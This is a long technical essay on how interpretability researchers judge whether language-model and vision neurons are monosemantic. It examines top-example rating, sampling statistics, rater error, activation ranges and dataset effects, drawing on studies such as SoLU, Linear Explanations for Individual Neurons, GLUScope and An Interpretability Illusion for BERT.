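A related problem is that the size of an activation in these models is not meaningful in itself. SoLU divides by a sum over the whole layer. In a layer of four neurons, an input of 4 stays at about 4 when the other inputs are zero, but becomes about 2 when another neuron also has an input of 4. A weighted share would count the first firing twice as much as the second. But LayerNorm cancels the division, so a model without the division would compute exactly the same outputs while giving the two firings equal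 activations. The weighted share can therefore change even when the model's behaviour does not.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper about the first error, saying that top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped that this would correlate with being monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least once researchers begin to optimise for it. SoLU does optimise for it, since it was designed to concentrate features in large activations on single neurons. They still find a shared theme among a neuron's top examples interesting, because it may mean that the neuron represents one feature more strongly than others. But they no longer consider it a good guide for experiments that aim to produce monosemantic models, which is how the 35% and 60% figures were used.

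### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest firings

If nearly all of a neuron's influence on the model came from its strongest firings, looking only at those would be harmless. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off one neuron at a time by setting its activation to zero, and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The neuron's impact $I$ on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the model's total. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and computed the share of its whole impact that falls on the top fraction $\beta$:

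$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top } \beta} |I|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |I|}$$

If all images mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$.

| Images with the highest activations | All layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| top 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
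| top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

*Average share of a neuron's total impact.*

A rater sees about fifteen images, and MILAN, an automatic labelling method, uses fifteen. On average, the fifteen images that activate a neuron most account for about a quarter of one percent of its activity. Even the top tenth of all images accounts for less than a third.

Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread quite evenly, which understates the impact of each strong firing. An image in the top 0.03% has almost nine times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of these images that their total impact is very small, as with the hundred court cases above.

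The exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models. A neuron in ResNet-50 produces a whole map of activations for each image, and Oikarinen and Weng used the map's average, which will often be above zero. If a language-model neuron is silent on most tokens, setting it to zero on those tokens has no effect, so its impact has to be more concentrated. The measure also takes absolute values, so many tiny changes in either direction can add up to a substantial share.

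They also found that a neuron's weaker firings can have a different theme from its stronger ones. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Labels based on the top examples cover only the snow. Another neuron responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so "bird" is a fair label over most of its range, and a rater who saw only the top examples would choose too narrow a label, such as one kind of bird.

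Their remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation on an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image. A label might then read "3 × snow + 1 × dog" (the numbers are invented). To find the weights, they first obtain the probabilities, either from human annotations or from a model that matches images with text. They fit a regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then build up the final label one concept at a time from the most promising candidates, stopping at ten concepts or when another one adds too little. The fit uses images from the whole range of activations. Because it predicts a number and not a yes or no, it avoids both errors.

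The results are better than those of earlier methods, but not good. For neurons near the output of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.38, against 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and checked how closely the model's loss on each image matched its original value. A perfect label would score 1, and a label no better than the neuron's average activation would score 0. Their labels scored 0.07. The cause could be poor labels, a poor method of predicting activations from them, or neurons that have no simple description. They suspect that the last of these is a large part of the cause.

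La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had tried a different way to cover the whole range. They divided a vision neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters by size and searched for a logical formula, such as one concept OR another, for each cluster. They argued that existing automatic methods use only the top 0.5% of activations, so someone comparing two networks could judge one uninterpretable when it was interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. They also found that changing the cut-off changed the kinds of label produced. Oikarinen and Weng accept the motivation but object to the result, since five formulas can involve 15 concepts per neuron, and a label that long is hard to use even if it is accurate.

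### Different concepts at different levels

A neuron that has an activation of 9 for snow and 3 for dogs is polysemantic by the definition used so far. But in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues argue that a unit active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activation levels for them are clearly distinct. They reason that you can tell from the level which concept is present.

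They score this with texts from labelled datasets, such as news stories sorted into world, sports, business and science. For each neuron they estimate the distribution of activations for each of the $k$ classes, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and compute a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the neuron behaves identically for every class and 1 if the classes never overlap. On the news stories, the neurons of Google's Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.37, and the features of two SAEs averaged 0.65 and 0.71. The ordering was the same on the four other datasets. ("Neuron" here means one number in a layer's hidden state, the list that passes from layer to layer, and not a neuron in an MLP layer.)

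Squaring a score gives the information, in bits, that the activation provides about the class, as a fraction of the maximum possible. With four equally likely classes the maximum is 2 bits, so a neuron scoring 0.37 provides about 0.27 bits. Some neurons separate the classes clearly, but knowing a typical neuron's activation would only slightly improve a guess about the topic.

Some of the same researchers had earlier picked neurons in a small Llama model and read news stories from the bottom, middle and top of their activation ranges (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025, *Neurons Speak in Ranges*). For one neuron that they associate mainly with science and technology, stories with activations near the average were about microchips and processors. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the bottom brought in sports and world news.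 The clearest examples of the concept were in the middle, so a rater shown only the top examples would have seen it mixed with business. A weighted share would not have helped either, because it treats a larger activation as more of the concept.

Haider and colleagues also used the ranges to try to stop models recognising one class. They suppressed a neuron's activations only when they fell within that class's usual range. This reduced the unintended damage to other classes by up to 25 percentage points compared with switching off the neuron entirely.

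A neuron isn't monosemantic just because it fires at different strengths for different concepts. Each time an MLP neuron fires, it adds a vector in the same direction to the model's hidden state, and its activation sets only the vector's length. If it fires at 9 for snow and 3 for dogs, then dogs have a third of the effect of snow, in the same direction, unless a later part of the model treats the two sizes differently. If the activation levels are separable, an observer can use them to tell the concepts apart, but the model may not make that distinction. Either way, the label "snow" is correct only if it also states the activation range.

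Magnitude can also hide the difference between two kinds of positive activation. In the gated neurons of most newer models, the activation is a product:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish has the same sign as its input, so $h$ is positive when both inputs are positive or both are negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that shows the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations separately. They demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, using about 20 million tokens of text. They knew from the neuron's weights that a positive activation pushes the model towards the word "again".

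| Gate | In | Activation | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | positive, up to 3.48 | no obvious pattern |
| + | − | negative, down to −5.12 | next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| − | + | negative | no obvious pattern |
| − | − | positive, up to 1.58 | "again" is often the next word, or a plausible one |

Only the last row has a pattern that clearly matches the weights. Its activations often occur on "once", for instance, as in "once again". They make up 17% of the total, and all are less than half the size of the neuron's positive maximum. A rater reading the examples with the largest positive activations would find "door" followed by "often" and "volcanoes" followed by "body", and would mark the neuron uninterpretable. Splitting the neuron into a positive and a negative unit, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, would not separate the two positive rows.

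The values in the last row are low partly because of the formula. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate is negative, $h$ can't exceed 0.28 times the size of $x_{\text{in}}$. For $h$ to reach 1.58, $x_{\text{in}}$ has to be about −5.7 or lower. A positive gate imposes no such limit. Sorting a gated neuron's firings by magnitude therefore tends to push one sign combination to the bottom of the list, whether or not it is the one with a clear meaning.

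### The dispute over weak firings

One criticism of how SAE features are labelled also applies to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Aizi (2024) accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations. But by Aizi's reading of the published graph, fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are that high, and the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own automatic rating. Aizi compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid" and worries that such names give a false sense of security.

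A commenter replied that magnitude matters, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter suggested using the weighted share, which is the sum of the feature's activations on Golden Gate text divided by the sum of all its activations.

Neither of them computed it, but by the earlier formula, if 10% of the firings fit the label, the weighted share reaches 80% only when those firings are on average 36 times as large as the rest. At 9 times, the share is 50%. Since no firing can exceed the maximum, a ratio of 36 requires the other firings to average less than 3% of it. That is possible for a feature with a very long tail of faint activity, but a person labelling the feature can't assume it.

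The commenter's premise is also about single firings, while Aizi's complaint is about the feature as a whole. The ResNet-50 results are consistent with both, since the strongest firings had by far the largest effect individually but a tiny effect in total. The reply is therefore a good reason to weight firings by size, but not to leave out the weak ones. Even the link between size and effect is weak when researchers compare different units. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, cites an example from the Anthropic paper in which only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the output most.

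The commenter concedes that small activations matter. Suppose a later feature combines the Golden Gate feature with one for positive sentiment. Somebody who understands the Golden Gate feature only at high activations can't explain what the later feature does when its Golden Gate input is low. Weak activations of several features could even represent something worrying, such as deception, when the features' labels all describe something else. As evidence against this possibility, the commenter notes that when Anthropic switched off a feature for errors in code, the model continued faulty code as though it contained no error. If weak activations of other features had also represented the error, the model should still have responded to it.

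How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. Aizi points out that steering a model by forcing a feature far above its usual maximum only requires the label to be right for the feature's strongest activity. But an alarm that shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature fires would go off constantly, because the feature also fires on plenty of text that has no errors. Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. Hiding all activity below about half of a feature's maximum, as Aizi suggests in reply to the commenter, would make the label accurate for the activity that remains visible, but the model would still use the hidden activity.

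## Judging from few tokens, few neurons and few raters

Huang's second objection is that raters judge from few tokens. Twenty snippets are a small sample even if the rater weighs every firing correctly, and a short calculation shows how much the rater could miss. Much the same calculation applies to the number of neurons a researcher tests in each model. The number of raters also matters, because people disagree and make mistakes.

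### The chance of missing a second concept

Suppose a neuron responds to law on most of its strong firings and to Korean text on a share $p$ of them. A rater reads $n$ independent examples of those firings. Each has a probability of $1-p$ of not being Korean, so the probability that the rater sees no Korean at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 20, the risk is 36%. To reduce it to 5%, the rater needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ examples, which comes to 59.

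| Second concept's share of firings | Chance that 20 examples include none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 20 examples include three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 32% |
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 79% |

The table includes the last column because one Korean snippet among 20 can look like an accident to a rater. Geva and colleagues counted a pattern only if it appeared in at least three examples. By that standard, a rater with 20 examples would recognise a concept that appears in 5% of examples about one time in thirteen, and would need 124 examples to have a 95% chance of recognising it.

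The same formula can be used to estimate how common exceptions could still be when a rater reads 20 examples and all of them fit the label. Setting $(1-p)^{20}$ equal to 0.05 gives a $p$ of about 14%. If exceptions were more common than that, all 20 examples would fit less than 5% of the time. So even when all 20 fit, a second concept could still account for one in eight of the neuron's firings.

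This hardly matters for the SoLU verdict, which allows 20% exceptions, but it matters to anyone who takes the verdict to mean that the neuron responds to only one concept. Reading more snippets would help, and at the SoLU raters' pace, 59 snippets would take only three to six minutes per neuron.

### How precise is 16 out of 20?

A neuron that only just passes the 80% rule might have 16 fitting examples out of 20. The 95% interval for its true share, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with that count, is roughly 58% to 92%. This is a Wilson score interval. With $\hat p$ as the observed share and $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

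$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 62% to 98% here. When all 20 examples fit, it gives 100% with no margin of error, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents such failures in language model tests with few questions, and considers the Wilson interval as an alternative. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Its derivation assumes a large sample, but according to *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021), it performs surprisingly well even on quite small ones.

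With an interval this wide, a fixed cut-off of 16 misclassifies many neurons near the boundary:

| True share that fits the label | Chance of at least 16 fits in 20 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

A neuron at 70% wrongly passes almost a quarter of the time, and one at exactly 80% wrongly fails more than a third of the time.

These figures assume that the examples are independent. The SoLU snippets were a few paragraphs long, and a neuron may fire several times in one snippet. If the snippet comes from a court report, all its firings probably fit "law", so the fifth tells the rater little that the first did not. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of firings by

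$$1 + (m-1)r$$

where $m$ is the number of firings per snippet and $r$ is the correlation between firings in the same snippet. Take 20 snippets with five firings each, of which 80% fit.

| Correlation within a snippet | Equivalent number of independent firings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71–87% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 64–90% |
| 1 | 20 | 58–92% |

A rater who counts 80 fitting firings out of 100 may therefore have learned no more than one who counts 16 out of 20. Snippets can also be related to each other. If the 20 come from only five documents, each entirely about one thing, the chance of missing a concept that makes up 5% of firings rises from 36% to 77%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that the usual CLT-based confidence interval remains unreliable on small samples even when corrected for clusters.

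### Why more top examples don't reveal weak firings

The calculations so far also assume that the examples are a random draw from the firings the label is supposed to cover. Top examples are instead the highest activations in one particular dataset, and at best they resemble the top examples from a similar dataset.

A rater who sees only the top examples will miss a concept that produces only weak activations. In $(1-p)^n$, $p$ must be the second concept's share of the examples the rater could see. If Korean text only ever produces weak activations, its share of the top examples is zero, so the chance of missing it is $(1-0)^n = 1$ however large $n$ gets.

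The earlier neuron has 100 strong firings on court cases and 10,000 weak ones on assorted text. A rater who starts with the strongest firings would have to read all 100 court cases before reaching an exception. In a dataset with ten times as much text, the rater would have to read about 1,000.

A completely random sample of 20 firings, by contrast, has an 82% chance of containing no court cases, so the rater would probably miss the concept that activates the neuron most strongly. The rater also can't extrapolate from the strongest firings to the weaker ones, which often have a different theme, as Oikarinen and Weng found in image models.

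### Sixty neurons per model

A percentage for a whole model also comes from a sample. The SoLU raters judged 60 neurons from each model, so 35% means about 21 neurons and 60% means 36.

| Comparison | Interpretable neurons | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical model size up to 40 layers | 36 of 60 against 21 of 60 | 25 points | 7 to 41 |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers | 144 of 240 against 84 of 240 | 25 points | 16 to 33 |
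| 64 layers | 25 of 60 against 20 of 60 | 8 points | −9 to 25 |

*SoLU against baseline. The counts for smaller models are approximate, because the published rates are.*

At a single model size, 60 neurons are enough to tell 60% from 35%, but not to measure the gap precisely. Elhage and colleagues argue partly from the gap's consistency across sizes, and the pooled figures support them. At 64 layers, the interval for the gap includes zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit and also with the full 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 8 points, they would have needed about 530 neurons from each model, or 18 to 35 hours of reading for that one comparison.

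Elhage and colleagues also describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters, the size of the 64-layer model. The fall in the SoLU rate from 60% to 42% is fairly convincing by itself, since chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. But the gap between the designs shrank by 17 points, and the interval for that change, roughly −3 to 36, includes zero. SoLU may therefore not have stopped helping in the largest model, although there are several theories about why it did.

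Small samples can also make two things look equal. Ye and colleagues found 14 of 50 plain neurons and 15 of 50 SAE features interpretable, a difference of 2 percentage points. The interval for that difference runs from −15 to 19 points, so this part of their evidence can't rule out a sizeable advantage for either.

All these intervals account only for chance in which neurons were sampled, and would be wider if they also accounted for chance in which raters judged them. Elhage and colleagues do not report how the three raters divided the neurons. Each neuron may have had one rater or all three. The overall baseline rate of about 35% is consistent with either, because the raters' individual rates of roughly 20%, 40% and 40% average 33%. If they split the work equally, each judged about 100 baseline neurons, and chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 20% and 40%,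 so the rater with the 20% rate was applying a stricter standard.

Anyone who wants to predict what a fourth rater would find therefore has a sample of three. The raters found gaps between SoLU and the baseline of about 40, 20 and 20 points, which average 27. A standard 95% interval from these three numbers runs from −2 to 55. That calculation is crude and, somewhat reassuringly, all three raters found a gap in the same direction. Adding raters would narrow the interval much more than adding neurons would.

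### A parallel from human neurons

Neuroscientists have had to work out how a neuron would respond to stimuli it was never shown. In the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, they had found cells that responded to different pictures of one celebrity but not to 100 pictures of other people and objects. This looked like evidence for "grandmother cells", which respond to one person or thing and nothing else. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) asked how many other things such a cell would respond to if the experiment could go on long enough.

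They defined a neuron's sparseness $a$ as the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds. Before the experiment, they treated every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the neuron then responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a neuron that responds to nothing, this is proportional to $(1-a)^S$, as before. For one that responds to a single picture out of 100, the most likely value of $a$ is 1%, and values up to about 4.6% remain plausible. Waydo and colleagues adopted an estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. A neuron that responds to 1% of those would respond to 100 to 300 objects, so a hundred pictures are far too few to show that a cell responds to only one.

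One cell's responses leave a wide range of possible values for $a$, so the researchers combined all the cells recorded in the same session, including those that never responded. The data contained 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session. A unit is a signal that the electrodes can separate from others, and it sometimes comes from several neurons. The mean estimate of $a$ was 0.54% with a strict threshold for what counted as a response and 1.2% with a looser one. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to some 50 to 150 of the objects a person knows.

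Waydo and colleagues thought this estimate was, if anything, too high, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and because the pictures showed people and places familiar to the patients. The estimate could instead be too low if some of the unresponsive units have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of them raised it to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues also acknowledged that the cells might signal familiarity rather than identity. In that case, the relevant total would be perhaps hundreds of recently encountered items, and each cell might stand for only one or a few.

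The weakest assumption was that all the neurons share the same $a$. At 0.54%, an average session should have contained about 16 responsive units, but the average was 8, so the responses came from fewer cells than the model predicted. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) tested the assumption on newer recordings, including 1,194 units from the hippocampus, with an average of 97 pictures per session. It compared a model in which all neurons have the same sparseness with one that has two groups.

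| Pictures the unit responded to | Observed units | Expected, one group | Expected, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 927 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

*Expected counts calculated from the published, rounded estimates.*

In the better model, about 6% of the neurons respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 94% respond to 0.1%. On the same estimate of how many objects a person knows, each neuron in the first group would respond to 260 to 780 objects, and each in the second to 10 to 30. Most of the neurons that responded to a single picture belong to the second group, so we should expect even these to respond to other things outside the experiment.

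Studying only the neurons that respond over-represents the broad group, which makes up 6% of all units but, by the model's figures, about 40% of those that responded to anything. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, a 2015 paper, reports that responsive neurons fired to a median of 2 out of about 105 pictures, and to 2.6% of pictures on average. That average is nearly five times Waydo and colleagues' estimate for all neurons, and counting only responsive cells probably explains much of the difference.

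A person labelling neurons in a language model can draw on far more data than the brain experimenters could, because a computer can record a neuron's activation on billions of tokens, but they are limited by how much they can read. The brain experiments provide better evidence about sparseness, because the experimenters chose their pictures without knowing what each cell preferred. Every picture that left a cell silent therefore gave them information about $a$. Top examples are selected because the neuron fired on them, so its sparseness can't be calculated from those examples alone.

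### How often raters are wrong

So far, we have assumed that raters correctly judge whether an example fits the label. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did so. The workers saw a label and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the concept. For ten neurons in ResNet-50, the researchers compared the workers' answers with the dataset's own labels and estimated an error rate of about 23%.

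An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), put rater error at 13%, based on five neurons chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard". Evidently, estimates of rater error also rest on small samples and vary with how easy the concepts are.

The workers were not judging whether a neuron had a single theme. They only labelled images, and the researchers then computed the correlation between the neuron's activations $a_i$ and the labels $c_i$ over all $N$ images:

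$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i - \mu_a}{\sigma_a} \cdot \frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. Unlike a score based on top examples, this covers weak firings and images on which the neuron is silent. The price is that somebody has to label every image. For 50,000 images, one neuron and one label, that costs about $600.

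When a concept is rare, an error rate of 23% means that most of the images a worker selects don't contain it. Suppose the concept is present in 50 of the 50,000 images. A single worker would correctly select about 39 of them and wrongly select about 11,500 of the others. Taking the majority vote of three workers cuts the error rate to 13% but still leaves about 6,700 false positives. With nine workers there are about 1,750.

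Their solution is to weigh the votes by Bayes' rule instead of counting them. If each worker errs at rate $\eta$, and $k$ of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, then

$$P(\text{present} \mid k) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{k}\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{k}\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{k}(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

where $\beta$ is the probability of the concept being present before anyone has voted. With $\eta$ at 23% and $\beta$ at 5%, three workers produce these results:

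| Workers who say "present" | Majority vote | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | 100% | 15% |
| 1 of 3 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0.1% |

When a concept is rare, two votes out of three are weak evidence that it is present, because two mistaken votes are more likely than the concept being there. The method works even better if $\beta$ varies by image. The researchers got a starting estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. If that estimate is 50%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 77%.

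They also reduced the number of images. If a concept appears in one image per thousand, 180 random images have an 84% chance of containing no example, so random sampling is wasteful. Importance sampling favours the images that matter most to the result. Ideally, each image's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the size of its term in the sum for $\rho$, but this requires knowing the labels in advance. So they used SigLIP's guesses in place of the labels, and mixed in 20% uniform sampling so that every image had some chance of selection.

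A sample chosen this way heavily over-represents images that show the concept and activate the neuron. Multiplying each image's term by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, corrects for this. An image that was 50 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much. Top examples are also a biased sample, but this method cannot correct the bias because images below the cut-off had no chance of being picked.

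Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and Bayesian pooling cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. A study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $2,160 instead of around $90,000. For each pair, three workers rated each of 180 images.

The labels in that study came from five automatic methods, and none did well, with average correlations of about 0.2 at best. The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* scored highest, probably because it is the only one that fits the whole range of activations. Two of the researchers had developed it. Newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to a focus on highly activating images, which makes the labels too specific.

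The pooling formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If a label is ambiguous, they may all misread it in the same way, and the formula will then give high confidence to a wrong answer. Better raters help more directly. On the ten test neurons, the workers' agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers, rating a sample of the same material, reached 0.77.

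The SoLU raters were researchers too, so 23% is probably a poor guess at their error rate, though they had the harder task of finding the concept themselves. If raters misjudge a fraction $e$ of the interpretable neurons and the same fraction of the uninterpretable ones, the measured difference between two models is multiplied by $1-2e$, and both percentages move towards 50%. At an error rate of 23%, a model in which 20% of the neurons are interpretable would appear to have 34%. Random errors can't explain why SoLU did better in a blinded comparison, and they may have made the measured gap smaller than the real one.

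### When people can tell two neurons apart

Comparing two neurons may be easier than judging one, since the rater doesn't have to decide what counts as good enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) had 71 Mechanical Turk workers compare pairs of neurons. For each pair, workers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each neuron, side by side, and chose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. A majority of three answers decided each of the 1,000 questions.

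They compared the answers with a computed monosemanticity score. A separate image model measures how similar each pair of images in a large dataset is. The neuron's score is the average similarity over all pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. A neuron that responds only to koalas scores close to 0.9.

When the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, the majority of workers agreed with the score on 55.7% of the questions. Agreement rose steadily with the difference, reaching 93.5% when the scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, and was 79.0% overall. If the questions were spread evenly, each band of 0.1 contained about 111 of them, and the confidence interval for the lowest band is roughly 46% to 65%, so agreement there was not clearly better than chance.

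These results also come from panels of three workers. If the three answers were independent and the questions in each band equally hard, a single worker would have agreed with the score about 54% of the time in the lowest band and 84% in the highest. One person can reliably tell a neuron that responds to koalas from one that responds to a jumble of things, but ranking two middling neurons takes many more judgements than anyone usually collects.

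The workers and the score can agree and both be wrong. The workers saw only top examples, and a sample of 16 images has a 44% chance of missing a concept that accounts for 5% of a neuron's strong firings. The score uses every image, though it gives weak activations little weight. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from images the workers never saw rather than from careless answers.

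## Seeing only part of the vocabulary and one kind of text

Huang's second objection is about both how many tokens a rater reads and which ones. Reading more text does not always help, because a corpus (a collection of text) can be large and still narrow. A rater who reads a million tokens of court reports will learn almost nothing about how a neuron responds to food, because the reports contain very few recipes.

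### How much of the vocabulary fits in 20 snippets

At 300 tokens per snippet, a SoLU rater's 20 snippets contain 6,000 tokens. Even if no token appeared twice, they would cover only 12% of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

In real text a few tokens appear constantly and most are rare. Zipf's law describes this roughly: the token ranked $r$ by frequency occurs $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its share of the text is

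$$f(r) = \frac{1}{rH}, \qquad H = \sum_{k=1}^{V} \frac{1}{k}$$

For GPT-2, $H$ is about 11.4, and the 100 most common tokens make up 45% of the text. The expected number of different tokens in a sample of $n$ is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{V} \left[1 - (1 - f(r))^n\right]$$

With $n$ = 6,000 this comes to about 2,600, or 5% of the vocabulary. Ten times as much text would raise it only to 29%. The true figure for a rater is probably lower, because the formula assumes independent tokens, but all 20 snippets made the same neuron fire and so tend to share a subject and the words that go with it.

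A token that occurs once per million has a 0.6% chance of appearing in 6,000 tokens. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the rater would need to read about 3 million tokens, by the same formula as for a missed second concept. That is 10,000 snippets, or 8 to 17 hours of reading per neuron at the SoLU raters' pace.

A computer picks the rater's snippets by searching a much larger dataset for the neuron's strongest firings. If a rare token causes one of these firings, the rater will see it, so for strong firings the coverage of the dataset matters more than the coverage of the snippets. But a label also covers tokens the rater hasn't seen. Labelling a neuron "law" implies something about how it responds to "subpoena" and "tort", and a rater who has seen neither can't tell whether the neuron fires on them weakly or not at all.

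### One neuron, three themes

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers use it mainly to represent sentences, not to write them. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
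- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 random extracts from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence. The researchers used the final layer's 768 numbers for this marker as an embedding, or summary, of the whole sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron.

Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about what various songs mean. Among the Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The model was the same each time, but each set of sentences suggests a different, convincing label.

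To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), and the rest were chosen at random. The annotators knew the corpus but not which type of set they were reading. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern. A pattern could be a subject, a phrase or a structural property such as length, and it had to fit at least three of the ten sentences.

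| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The SoLU experiment had no random sets like these, so nobody knows how often its raters would have found a theme where there was none. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random sets, and only one did in a further 38%. On average, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of random sets, compared with 84% of the neurons' sets. Most of the patterns in the top examples were probably real features of those sentences, but studies with one rater per neuron are likely to include a good number of false ones.

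The random directions are a bigger problem for anyone labelling neurons. Their top sentences shared a pattern as often as the neurons' did, although we have no reason to expect a random mixture of 768 numbers to represent a concept. In this model, a theme among the top examples was therefore no evidence that a neuron was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. It is unclear how many neurons this average covers, because the published counts add up to about one set per neuron, but comparing corpora requires several. One set can also contain two patterns. The standard for counting a pattern was lower than in the SoLU experiment, since patterns fitted an average of 6.8 sentences out of ten and many would fail an 80% rule.

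### Three possible causes

The first explanation is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. The embeddings of the four corpora form separate clusters, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. A neuron's top examples from a corpus lie at the edge of that corpus's region, and the edges of different regions need not contain the same kind of sentence.

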